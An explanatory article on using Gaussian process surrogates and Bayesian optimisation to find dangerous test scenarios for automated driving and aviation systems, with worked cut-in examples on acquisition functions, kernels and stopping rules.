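# Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation for finding dangerous test scenarios

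## What does searching for dangerous test scenarios mean, and why not run them all?

Scenario-based testing checks the safety of an automated system by putting it through chosen situations, usually in a computer simulation, and recording what happens. Researchers and carmakers use it mostly for automated driving, and aviation engineers use it on systems such as software that finds a runway in a camera image. A simulator can stage far more situations than anyone has time to run, so testers need a way to pick the ones in which the system is likely to fail. Bayesian optimisation is one family of methods for this. After each test, it updates a statistical model (most often a Gaussian process) that predicts the results of tests not yet run, and uses the predictions to choose the next test.

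Driving on real roads is not enough to test an automated driving system. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, report that a system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage, such as a pedestrian crossing close in front of the car. Standards bodies and regulators have also moved towards using scenarios. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, name two documents that include them in safety assessment: the SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality") standard and UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping.

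### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

The word "scenario" can mean anything from a sentence to a file of exact numbers. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, divided scenarios into three levels, which Zhou and colleagues found to be the most common classification in earlier reviews. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "on a motorway, a car in the next lane cuts in ahead of the tested car". A logical scenario turns the words into named parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, and it is the only kind a simulator can run. Menzel and colleagues wanted all three levels because experts who look for hazards early in development work in ordinary language, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of physical quantities, and a repeatable test needs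 exact values.

In one version of the cut-in, the other car enters the lane at 20 metres per second and holds that speed. The main parameter is the gap between the two cars at the moment of the cut-in, from 5 to 55 metres. The other is the closing speed, which is how much faster the tested car is travelling at that moment, from 0 to 10 metres per second. These ranges are illustrative, but *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022) uses a similar set-up, in which the initial gap and its rate of change are the only parameters. Because the other car never changes speed, these two numbers determine how the run will go for a given tested car. A gap of 20 metres with a closing speed of 5 metres per second is one concrete scenario. Both ranges are continuous, so there are infinitely many concrete scenarios.

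Researchers have to judge which parameters to include, and other studies describe a cut-in differently; *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) uses three. A logical scenario can also include conditions (an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes) and probabilities. When the probabilities describe how often each combination of parameter values occurs in real use, they form the operational distribution. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* took its distribution from 414,770 cut-ins in a University of Michigan collection of ordinary driving data. A tester still has to add pass/fail criteria to turn a concrete scenario into a test case, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020).

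### From a test run to a number

A simulated run produces positions and speeds for every moment. To compare runs, testers reduce each one to a criticality metric, a number that measures how close the run came to harm. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes miss distance, or closest approach, as a common choice for collision avoidance. In the cut-in, this is the smallest gap over the whole run. It might be 12 metres if the tested car brakes in good time, and it is zero in a crash. A pass or fail result would treat smallest gaps of 12 metres and half a metre the same, although a slightly harder version of the half-metre run might well end in a crash. The metric keeps that difference, which a search needs in order to move towards more dangerous scenarios.

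Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both moved as a motion model predicts. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it the most used criticality metric and traces it to work by Hayward in 1972. For one car following another at constant speeds, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second give 4 seconds. Its serious weakness is that the value is infinite whenever the model predicts no collision, as *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) explains in detail. If a tested car is 1 metre behind another at exactly the same speed, the moment looks safe by time to collision but dangerous by gap. The problem is worse at intersections, where two paths may cross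 but the model rarely puts both cars at the crossing point at the same instant. Westhofen and colleagues advise against relying on time to collision alone there.

Time to collision works better for cut-ins, and it is used in law. UN Regulation 157 (Lexploria's copy) defines a lane-keeping system's duty towards a car cutting in partly by a gap that corresponds to a calculated time to collision. The duty also depends on the other car keeping its lower speed and on its sideways movement having been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

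Time to collision has a value at every instant, so someone must decide how to reduce it to one number per run. The minimum is the obvious choice. Westhofen and colleagues list others, such as the total time the value is below a threshold, and think it is too early to call any of them best in general.

Requirements with several parts need a more general metric. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, a requirement might be "the gap always stays above 2 metres". Its robustness is a number that is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and the size of the number is the margin. In this example, the robustness is the smallest value of (gap − 2) over the run, so a smallest gap of 12 metres gives +10 and a smallest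 gap of 0.5 metres gives −1.5.

Longer requirements follow the same pattern. "Always" takes the minimum value over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. The rule's robustness at any moment is the larger of (horizontal separation − 500) and (vertical separation − 100), because either separation is enough on its own. The robustness of the whole run is the smallest of these values.

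Robustness is an imperfect guide. Corso and colleagues warn that it can be non-smooth, and that a variable with large values can swamp the others. For example, if a requirement combines a gap in metres with a time to collision in seconds, computing its robustness means comparing 10 metres with 3 seconds as if the units were the same. The sign also depends on whether the tester's formula describes safe or dangerous behaviour. *Finding Needles in Haystack* specifies the dangerous outcome, a time to collision that eventually drops below 1, so a run that satisfies its formula is dangerous. The formulas below use the more common convention, in which negative values mean failure.

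### Three tasks for a tester who cannot look inside

Most of these methods treat the system as a black box, meaning that the tester only passes inputs and observes outputs. Corso and colleagues apply the term to systems whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about, including large neural networks even when their owner can read every weight. White-box methods such as formal verification use the system's internals and can prove that no failure exists, but they often have difficulty with large systems. Black-box methods can test almost any system that runs, though they can't provide such a proof.

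Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) give an example from outside driving, a runway detector, in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They describe each landing approach by two numbers, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. They simulate the runway image from those numbers, feed it to a neural network, and record a fail if the network failed to detect the runway and a pass otherwise, with no miss distance to measure.

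Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. Here x is a concrete scenario, r(x) is the robustness of its run, and p(x) is the scenario's probability density under the operational distribution.

- Falsification is the search for any x with r(x) < 0. In the cut-in, a crash at a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second would do, however seldom drivers cut in like that.
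- Most-likely-failure analysis is the search for the x with the largest p(x) among all those with r(x) < 0. The answer may be a much milder cut-in, one that happens every day and that the tested car only just gets wrong.
- Failure probability estimation is the calculation of P = ∫ 1{r(x) < 0} p(x) dx, where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. P is the chance that a scenario drawn from the operational distribution ends in failure.

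A single failure can be very useful to a developer who is fixing bugs, but a certification authority will want to know how often failures happen. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods because they tend to converge on one failure, such as the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure probability achieves all three tasks, because it requires knowing roughly where the failures lie and how likely each one is. That seems right, though it would be much more work than necessary for a developer who wanted only one failure.

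### What brute force costs

The simplest plan is to choose a few values for each parameter and run every combination. This is reasonable with two parameters. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) varied the initial speeds of two cars from 20 to 35 metres per second in steps of 1, giving 256 cut-ins. With k values for each of d parameters, the number of runs is k to the power d, which soon becomes too many to carry out. The table assumes eleven values per parameter and one minute per run on a single machine.

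| Parameters | Tests | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 1,331 | 22 hours |
| 4 | 14,641 | 10 days |
| 6 | 1,771,561 | 3.4 years |
| 10 | 25,937,424,601 | 49,000 years |

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a motion planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed, as the car came up behind another vehicle on a two-lane highway. Their first grid had eleven values for each vehicle's speed and for the initial distance between them, which required 1,331 runs. They then added the car's sideways position in its lane, wind gusts and road friction. To keep the six-parameter grid down to 19,800 runs, they cut the number of values for each speed from eleven to five, which widened the speed steps from 2 to 5 metres per second. A grid can miss a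 failure region, meaning a set of neighbouring scenarios that all make the system fail, if the region is narrower than the step between grid points.

More computers help up to a point. A thousand machines would finish the full six-parameter grid in about 30 hours, but a ten-parameter grid would take them 49 years. A team still developing its software also has to test again after each change.

A grid also gives no failure probability by itself. In the three-parameter grid of Awasthi and colleagues, the planner failed in 108 of 1,331 runs, or 8%. The car left the road in 56 of these, and in the other 52 the planner could find no valid plan to begin with. The same planner failed in 35% of runs in the six-parameter grid, whose new ranges included icy roads and gales. The failure rate depends on the ranges the tester picks, and a grid counts a rare combination of conditions as heavily as a common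 one.

Plain random sampling, or Monte Carlo, draws N scenarios from the operational distribution and estimates the failure probability p as the fraction that fail. Unlike with a grid, the number of runs needed depends on how rare failures are, not on the number of parameters. The estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(pN) when p is small, and setting this to 10% gives N = 100/p, so the tester needs about a hundred failures.

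For p = 0.0001, a relative standard error of 10% takes a million runs, or nearly two years at a minute each. The estimate will still miss by more than 10% about one time in three, and halving the error takes four million runs. Even replaying all 414,770 recorded cut-ins would turn up only about 41 failures at that rate, for a relative error of roughly 15%. Falsification by random sampling takes fewer runs, 10,000 on average for the first failure, but that is still a week of computing. Importance sampling, which draws likely failures more often and corrects for this afterwards, can reduce the number of runs an estimate needs if the tester has some idea of where the failures are.

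Grid sampling and plain random sampling both choose scenarios without using the results of earlier tests. Yet neighbouring scenarios usually have similar results. If a cut-in at 20 metres leaves a smallest gap of 12 metres, a cut-in at 21 metres will very probably leave about the same gap, so it is hardly worth the minute it takes to run. If a cut-in at 10 metres leaves a smallest gap of 1 metre, a cut-in at 9 metres is worth testing. The three-parameter grid of Awasthi and colleagues shows this pattern: the most extreme runs were close together, where the relative speed was high and the initial distance short. A tester can therefore use past results to spend the remaining runs where a failure looks likely or where no nearby scenario has been tested.

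## How do a Gaussian process and Bayesian optimisation choose the next test?

Researchers call the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation a surrogate because it stands in for the slow simulator. The surrogate gives every untested scenario a predicted result and a standard deviation. An acquisition function turns those two numbers into a score, and the scenario with the best score runs next.

### Where the method comes from

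*Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998) traces this kind of surrogate to mining. In the early 1960s, geologists used core samples from a few drill holes to estimate how much ore lay between them. Their technique, kriging, is closely related to Gaussian process regression. In 1964, Harold Kushner used a random-function model to search for the highest point of an unknown curve, and Jonas Mockus and others developed the idea during the 1970s.

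Jones worked at General Motors, and the 1998 paper mentions car crash simulations that take twenty hours each. Its algorithm, efficient global optimisation (EGO), fits a Gaussian process to a small first set of runs and then adds one run at a time. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) credits the paper with making the method popular. It is less clear who first thought of each acquisition function. Roman Garnett, who wrote a textbook on the subject, argued at a seminar in November 2025 that the literature almost always gets this wrong (Branke, Hutter and colleagues, *Bayesian Optimisation*).

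Engineers mostly use Bayesian optimisation to find good designs, but safety testers use the same mathematics to find dangerous runs. The formulas below are for minimising a metric that falls as danger increases, such as minimum distance or robustness. If the metric rises with danger, the signs are reversed.

### How the surrogate predicts a test

Let f(x) be the result of running concrete scenario x. The tester knows f only at the scenarios already tested. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over the functions that f might be, in which the values of f at any finite set of scenarios have a joint normal distribution. The tester has to supply a prior mean m(x), the expected result before any tests, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the results of scenarios x and x′.

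Awasthi and colleagues used the squared-exponential kernel for their motion planner:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

Here s is the standard deviation before any tests, and ℓᵢ is the length scale of parameter i. If two cut-ins differ in only one parameter, the correlation between their results is 0.61 when the difference is one length scale, 0.14 when it is two, and 0.01 when it is three. Each parameter has its own length scale because a change of one metre in the gap may not matter as much as a change of one metre per second in the closing speed. Other kernels describe rougher functions.

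After n tests, Bayes' rule gives f(x) a new normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μ(x) = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the tested scenarios. The vector k(x) holds the kernel values between x and each tested scenario, and y − m holds the differences between the results and the prior mean. The prediction is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of those differences. The second formula does not contain y, so for a given kernel, the standard deviation depends on where the tests are, not on their results.

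### The cut-in after two tests

In this example of the cut-in, which uses invented numbers, the closing speed is fixed, so the gap is the only parameter. The metric is the minimum distance between the cars during the run. The prior mean is 3 metres at every gap, the prior standard deviation is 2 metres and the length scale is 10 metres. A test at a gap of 10 metres gave a minimum distance of 2 metres, and a test at 20 metres gave 4 metres.

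The prediction for a gap of 5 metres takes four steps.

1. Correlate the two tests with each other. They are 10 metres apart, so the correlation is exp(−10²/200) = 0.607.
2. Correlate the new gap with each test. It is 5 metres from the first test and 15 metres from the second, which gives exp(−5²/200) = 0.882 and exp(−15²/200) = 0.325.
3. Find the weights. The matrix product k(x)ᵀK⁻¹ amounts to solving w₁ + 0.607w₂ = 0.882 and 0.607w₁ + w₂ = 0.325, and the solution is w₁ = 1.085 and w₂ = −0.333.
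4. Compute the mean and variance. The mean is 3 + 1.085 × (2 − 3) − 0.333 × (4 − 3) = 1.58 metres. The variance is 4 × (1 − 1.085 × 0.882 + 0.333 × 0.325) = 0.60, so the standard deviation is 0.78 metres.

The same steps give the predictions for gaps of 30 and 40 metres.

| Gap | Correlation with the 10 m test | Correlation with the 20 m test | Weights | Predicted minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
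| 5 m | 0.882 | 0.325 | 1.085, −0.333 | 1.58 ± 0.78 m |
| 30 m | 0.135 | 0.607 | −0.368, 0.830 | 4.20 ± 1.48 m |
| 40 m | 0.011 | 0.135 | −0.112, 0.203 | 3.32 ± 1.97 m |

The prediction at 5 metres is lower than either result so far because the minimum distance fell from 4 to 2 metres as the gap shrank, and the negative weight on the 20-metre test extends that trend to 5 metres. A 95% interval for the result at 5 metres runs from 0.06 to 3.11 metres, so a near miss is quite possible.

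At 40 metres the nearest test is two length scales away and has little influence, so the prediction has almost returned to the prior, 3 ± 2 metres. The prior mean is the same at every gap, so it doesn't reflect what any driver would expect, that a gap of 40 metres is safer than one of 20. A tester who is sure of this trend can include it in the prior mean m(x), for example as a straight line or a low-order polynomial, which Frazier describes as an option. Jones and colleagues found that a constant was enough for their problems because the predictions depended mostly on the correlations.

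A constant prior mean still needs a sensible value. Moss and colleagues note that users generally set it to zero when they know nothing in advance. If the metric is minimum distance, a prior mean of zero makes the model predict a collision wherever there are no tests. Subtracting the average result from the data first avoids this.

### Fitting the length scale

Nobody knows the right length scale beforehand. The usual approach is to choose the kernel settings under which the observed results would have been most probable. This probability is the marginal likelihood, and its logarithm is

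log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log|K| − ½ n log 2π

where |K| is the determinant of K. The first term is very negative when the results clash with the correlations, as when two neighbouring tests return very different values. The second term works against settings that would allow almost any results, such as a very short length scale or a large s. The last term is a constant.

Two tests are too few to fit a length scale. For the two cut-in tests, with the prior mean and standard deviation held fixed, the log marginal likelihood is −4.60 at a length scale of 20 metres, −3.63 at 10 metres and −3.50 at 5 metres, and it rises towards −3.47 as the length scale shrinks to zero. It rises because one result was above the prior mean and the other below it, which is slightly more probable if the two results are uncorrelated. But a length scale of zero would make the prediction 3 ± 2 metres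 at every untested gap, and the search would be no better than picking gaps at random.

Frazier describes two remedies. The tester can put a prior distribution on the length scale, which penalises absurd values even when they fit the data well. Or the program can average its predictions over many plausible length scales instead of choosing one, though that takes more computing.

Even with a sensible fit, σ is a little too small, because its formula treats the fitted settings as if they were known exactly. Jones and colleagues think this has no serious consequences, but they insist on checking the model before relying on it. They leave out each test in turn, predict it from the others, and count how many standard deviations the true result lies from the prediction. They expect every result to be within about three. One standard test function with two inputs failed the check after 21 runs,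 with an error of about four standard deviations. It passed after they replaced the function's values with their logarithms. The predictions were still not very accurate, but the standard deviations now gave a fair idea of the errors.

### Four acquisition functions

The acquisition function has to balance a low prediction against a large uncertainty. Four acquisition functions are in common use. Here f_min is the lowest result so far (2 metres in the example), and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density.

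**Probability of improvement** is the chance that the next result will be lower than the lowest so far by at least a margin ξ:

PI(x) = Φ((f_min − ξ − μ(x)) / σ(x))

*A New Knowledge Gradient-based Method for Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2021) gives this form for minimisation and uses the margin to set how much improvement the search looks for. With no margin, the chance is 70% at a gap of 5 metres, 7% at 30 metres and 25% at 40 metres.

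The choice of test depends heavily on the margin. Without one, the highest score between 5 and 55 metres is just below 10 metres, beside a test already run, rather than at any of these three gaps. The model gives a gap of 9 metres an 85% chance of improvement, rising towards 88% as the gap approaches 10, but the improvement there would be a few centimetres at most. With a margin of 2 metres, only a minimum distance of zero or less counts as an improvement. The chance is then about 2% at a gap of 5 metres and 5% at 40 metres, which reverses the order of those two candidates.

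**Expected improvement** takes the size of the improvement into account. If the next result is y, the improvement is f_min − y when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its average over the predicted distribution is

EI(x) = (f_min − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (f_min − μ(x)) / σ(x)

At 5 metres z is 0.54, and the expected improvement is 0.418 × 0.705 + 0.777 × 0.345 = 0.56 metres. At 40 metres z is −0.67, and the expected improvement is −1.316 × 0.252 + 1.974 × 0.319 = 0.30 metres. About half of the score at 5 metres comes from the first term, because the prediction is already below 2 metres. At 40 metres the prediction is well above 2 metres and the first term is negative, so the whole score comes from the uncertainty.

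**The lower confidence bound** is an optimistic guess, from the point of view of someone hoping to find a failure:

LCB(x) = μ(x) − κσ(x)

The next test is the scenario with the lowest bound. For maximisation, Moss and colleagues give an upper bound, which adds the standard deviations instead of subtracting them. The tester chooses κ, and a larger κ gives uncertainty more weight.

**Thompson sampling** draws one whole function at random from the GP and tests the scenario where that function is lowest. In the example, each draw is a random curve that passes through 2 metres at a gap of 10 metres and 4 metres at a gap of 20 metres. The draws are similar close to those gaps and differ widely far from them. If the choice were only between gaps of 5 and 40 metres, the method would choose 5 metres about four times in five and 40 metres otherwise, because those are the proportions of draws in which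 each gap has the lower value. It has no setting to adjust.

### Exploration and exploitation

The acquisition functions disagree about the three candidate gaps.

| Acquisition function | 5 m | 30 m | 40 m | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement, no margin | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 5 m |
| Expected improvement | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 5 m |
| Lower bound, κ = 1 (lowest is best) | 0.80 | 2.72 | 1.34 | 5 m |
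| Lower bound, κ = 2 (lowest is best) | 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.63 | 40 m |

A test at 5 metres is exploitation because it follows up a result that already looks bad. A test at 40 metres is exploration because it goes where the model has little information. In this example, the lower bound's choice switches from 5 metres to 40 metres when κ rises above 1.45. No calculation can show which choice is better without knowing f. A run at 40 metres wastes a minute if the tested car behaves sensibly, but it may be the only way to find a software fault that makes the car misjudge distant cars.

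The bound of −0.63 metres is physically impossible, since a distance cannot be negative. It arises because a normal distribution has no lower limit and the model has no information about the physics. The negative value does little harm when the scores only rank scenarios, but it is not a usable forecast.

Pure exploitation means testing wherever the prediction is lowest. Jones and colleagues show how this fails on a curve with two valleys. After five tests, the lowest prediction is at the bottom of the shallower valley, and each further test only measures that valley more precisely. Testing wherever the standard deviation is largest is no better, because it ignores the results. On the same curve, expected improvement is at first highest in the shallower valley, at 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 12. After a test there, the highest expected improvement moves to 8.8, in a part of the range with few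 tests.

The cut-in follows the same pattern. Suppose the test at a gap of 5 metres gives a result of 1.5 metres, close to the prediction. Expected improvement then falls almost to zero for gaps between 5 and 10 metres, because the model can now predict those results well and none is likely to be much below 1.5 metres. Expected improvement is now highest at a gap of 55 metres, where it is 0.26 metres, so the search moves from the shortest gap to the longest. A prior mean that rose with the gap would have made that jump less likely.

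Frazier shows that expected improvement is the best possible rule when one test remains, the results have no noise and the tester must report a scenario that has actually been run. When more tests remain, it might be worth running one that gives the model information useful for later tests. Planning several tests ahead usually takes too much computation. In the few special problems where researchers could compute the best plan, simple rules that consider only the next test performed almost as well.

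### The full loop

Bayesian optimisation repeats a short cycle:

1. Run a set of seed tests spread over the parameter ranges.
2. Fit the GP, including its length scales, to all the results so far.
3. Find the scenario with the best acquisition score.
4. Run that scenario in the simulator and compute the metric.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, unless it is time to stop.

The seed tests give the surrogate its first data. A common design is the Latin hypercube. To place 16 tests, the tester divides each parameter's range into 16 equal slices and arranges the tests so that every slice of every parameter contains exactly one. A four-by-four grid of 16 tests includes only four different gaps and four different closing speeds, while the Latin hypercube includes 16 of each. An alternative is a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points that stay evenly spread as more of them are used,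 so the tester can add seeds later without starting again.

Opinions differ on how many seeds to use. Jones and colleagues recommend about ten per parameter. Awasthi and colleagues quote a rule of two to five per parameter and used five. These recommendations give a range of 4 to 20 runs for the two-parameter cut-in.

The positions of the seeds matter too. In a talk that Branke and colleagues summarise, Antonio Candelieri said that the random starting design still strongly affects how well Bayesian optimisation performs. Researchers therefore repeat the whole search from many starting designs and report the spread of results. A tester with slow simulations can usually run only one search, which may perform badly because of its starting design.

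Step 3 is itself an optimisation problem, but it is much faster to solve because computing a score doesn't require a simulation. With one or two parameters, the program can score a fine grid of scenarios, but with more it has to search. The search is awkward because expected improvement is zero at every tested scenario, has a peak between most neighbouring tests, and is almost flat over large areas. An ordinary hill-climbing method can easily stop on a minor peak. Jones and colleagues used branch and bound, which divides the space into boxes and discards any box that provably cannot contain the highest score. Frazier reports good results with a standard gradient-based method, which is possible because the score has derivatives even though the simulator supplies none.

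Fitting the GP also takes longer as the search goes on. Moss and colleagues point out that the fitting time grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests multiplies the time by eight. This hardly matters for the usual search of a few hundred slow simulations. If a run takes only a few milliseconds, the same computer time might be better used for random tests.

### When to stop

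A tester doing falsification can stop at the first failure. Otherwise the search most often ends when the budget runs out.

EGO stops when the highest expected improvement anywhere is less than 1% of the best value found. Jones and colleagues tested this rule on four standard functions with two to six inputs, and the algorithm stopped after 28 to 84 runs, including the seeds. It had come within 1% of the true minimum on two of the functions but was still 1.7% and 1.9% away on the other two. On the six-input function, it stopped after 84 runs but would have needed 121 to get within 1%.

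The paper gives two reasons why the search can stop too early. Expected improvement measures the gain from one more test, which is less than the gain from all the tests that could follow. The standard deviations are also slightly too small because they leave out the uncertainty in the fitted length scales. Requiring the score to stay below 1% for two tests in a row brought both errors down to 0.6% or less.

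A percentage tolerance is a poor choice for minimum distance. As the worst result approaches zero, so does 1% of it, so the rule might never stop the search. A fixed tolerance, such as 5 centimetres, would make more sense.

### Noisy simulators

So far each scenario has had one definite result. Many simulators add randomness, for example in the sensor readings or the behaviour of other drivers, so the same scenario gives a different minimum distance each time. The GP can allow for this by adding the noise variance to every diagonal entry of K. If repeated runs of the cut-in scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the prediction at a gap of 10 metres changes from exactly 2 metres to 2.14 ± 0.48 metres. The prediction rises because, in the model, part of the low result there is now due to noise. The program normally estimates the noise variance along with the length scales.

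Noise makes expected improvement less reliable, because the lowest result so far may be low only by chance. Frazier describes a common workaround that replaces f_min with the best predicted mean among the tested scenarios. Another acquisition function, the knowledge gradient, measures how much a test is expected to improve the best predicted mean anywhere in the space. It can do much better than expected improvement when there is a lot of noise, but it takes more computation. It would also assign value to repeating a suspicious test, which testers sometimes should do.

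The standard model assumes that the noise is normal and has the same variance everywhere. This assumption is doubtful for near misses, since a tiny difference in timing could decide whether a borderline cut-in ends in a crash, while the same difference would hardly change an easy one. A second GP can model how the noise variance changes from scenario to scenario, but this adds settings to fit.

### Several tests at once

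The basic loop runs one test at a time and uses each result to choose the next, so with ten machines, nine would be idle. Running the ten highest-scoring scenarios from the same surrogate in parallel would be little better, since those scenarios are likely to be almost identical.

To extend expected improvement to a batch, the program computes the improvement expected from the best result in the batch. It then has to choose all the scenarios together, which is a harder search, although Frazier cites an implementation that handled as many as 128 tests at a time. An approximation called the constant liar needs less computation. The program chooses one scenario, refits the surrogate as if that scenario had already returned a result (usually the predicted mean), and chooses another.

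In the cut-in example after two tests, the first machine would test a gap of 5 metres, and the program would enter 1.58 metres as a placeholder result. The expected improvement near that gap would then drop almost to zero, so the second machine would test a gap of 55 metres. The real results replace the placeholders when they arrive. Thompson sampling doesn't need placeholders, because each machine can use its own random draw.

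### Why the tests bunch together

Bayesian optimisation was designed to find a single best value, which in safety testing is the single worst case. In the earlier example, the gap must always stay above 2 metres. Suppose the search has found a scenario with a robustness of −1.5, and there are two candidates for the next test. One is close to the known failure and has a predicted robustness of −1.4 ± 0.2. The other is in a distant part of the space and has a predicted robustness of −0.5 ± 0.3, so the surrogate gives it a 95% chance of also being a failure.

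The expected improvement is 0.04 for the neighbour and 0.00003 for the distant candidate. The distant failure would very probably be new to the developers and may have a different cause, but it is unlikely to be worse than −1.5. The acquisition function therefore scores it close to zero, and the next tests measure the known failure more exactly. Awasthi and colleagues saw this with probability of improvement, where new tests stayed close to a failure once the search had found one.

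More exploration helps only partly. A larger κ or a larger margin sends tests to uncertain areas, but the search still aims for a result lower than the worst one so far. Neither setting prioritises a failure region that the model already predicts with confidence and that is milder than the known worst case.

The obstacle is the objective, not the surrogate, so the tester can keep the same GP and pursue a different objective by changing the acquisition function. For example, the straddle rule gives higher scores to uncertain scenarios whose predicted result is near the pass/fail threshold. Moss and colleagues replaced minimisation entirely. They use acquisition functions to find unexplored areas, refine the edges of known failure regions and draw further tests from inside those regions according to how likely each scenario is in operation.

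## What does the method assume about smoothness, and what happens when that is wrong?

A surrogate fitted to two cut-in tests predicts the result at every untested gap, and those predictions depend heavily on the kernel. If the tested car's behaviour changes less smoothly with the gap than the kernel assumes, the surrogate can assign a near-zero probability of danger to a dangerous scenario.

### What a kernel assumes

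The usual kernels assume that the tested system gives similar results in neighbouring scenarios. Most are also stationary, meaning that the correlation between two results depends only on how far apart the scenarios are, not on where they lie in the parameter ranges. With the squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 10 metres, the results at gaps of 10 and 12 metres have a correlation of 0.98, and so do the results at gaps of 50 and 52 metres.

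Stationarity is a doubtful assumption for driving. Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, describe a cut-in by the time gap between the cars. The minimum time to collision may hardly differ between gaps of 10 and 8 seconds but can differ greatly between gaps of 3 seconds and 1 second. A stationary kernel gives both pairs the same correlation because the gaps in each pair differ by 2 seconds. All the Gaussian process methods in the paper's review of scenario-based testing used stationary kernels.

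The assumption also affects the surrogate's standard deviation. Two metres from the nearest test, the standard deviation is about the same near a crash as in a part of the range where nothing dangerous happens.

Stationary kernels differ in how rough a function they allow. The Matérn family has a smoothness setting, usually 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2. The kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel as this setting grows. In the table, r is the distance between two scenarios measured in length scales, so r = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²). Multiplying the correlation by s² gives the covariance.

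| Kernel | Correlation | Functions it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn 1/2 | exp(−r) | Continuous but jagged, with no definite slope |
| Matérn 3/2 | (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r) | A continuous slope, but no definite curvature |
| Matérn 5/2 | (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5 r) | A continuous slope and curvature |
| Squared exponential | exp(−r²/2) | Derivatives of every order |

The kernels differ most at short distances. For two scenarios a tenth of a length scale apart, the correlation is 0.995 under the squared exponential and 0.905 under Matérn 1/2. The squared exponential assumes extreme smoothness. In principle, anyone who knew a function this smooth exactly over a short stretch could work out its values everywhere else. None of the four kernels allows a true jump, although Matérn 1/2 allows changes steep enough to look like one.

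### A failure between two passed tests

Suppose that the emergency-braking software in the cut-in example switches modes at a gap of about 15 metres, and that a fault in the switch makes the car brake too late there. The software works at gaps of 10 and 20 metres, so the two tests still return minimum distances of 2 and 4 metres. If a failure means a minimum distance below 1 metre, both tests pass.

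With the squared-exponential kernel, the prediction at 15 metres has a correlation of 0.8825 with each test, and the two tests have a correlation of 0.6065 with each other. Each test therefore gets a weight of 0.8825 / 1.6065 = 0.5493. One result is a metre below the prior mean and the other is a metre above it, so their effects cancel and the predicted minimum distance is 3.0 metres. The variance is 4 × (1 − 2 × 0.5493 × 0.8825) = 0.12, so the standard deviation is 0.35 metres. A result of 1 metre would be 5.7 standard deviations below the prediction.

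Repeating the calculation with Matérn 1/2 gives correlations of 0.607 and 0.368. The weights are 0.443 each, the predicted distance is again 3.0 metres, and the variance is 4 × (1 − 2 × 0.443 × 0.607) = 1.85. The standard deviation is 1.36 metres, so a distance of 1 metre is only 1.5 standard deviations below the prediction.

| Kernel, length scale 10 m | Predicted minimum distance at 15 m | Probability of less than 1 m |
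|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 3.0 ± 0.35 m | 5 in a billion |
| Matérn 5/2 | 3.0 ± 0.63 m | 0.07% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 3.0 ± 0.82 m | 0.8% |
| Matérn 1/2 | 3.0 ± 1.36 m | 7% |

The data are the same in every row, but the last probability is about 14 million times the first. The kernel also affects which test is chosen next. Expected improvement at 15 metres is 0.18 metres under Matérn 1/2 and 0.0002 metres under the squared exponential, so a search with the squared exponential would have almost no chance of testing that gap.

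Neither model was fitted to any data on the car's behaviour at 15 metres, so neither failure probability, 7% or 5 in a billion, is a measurement. The length scale matters as much as the kernel, and two tests are too few to settle the choice of either. With a length scale of 5 metres, the squared-exponential model predicts 3.0 ± 1.19 metres and a 5% probability of failure.

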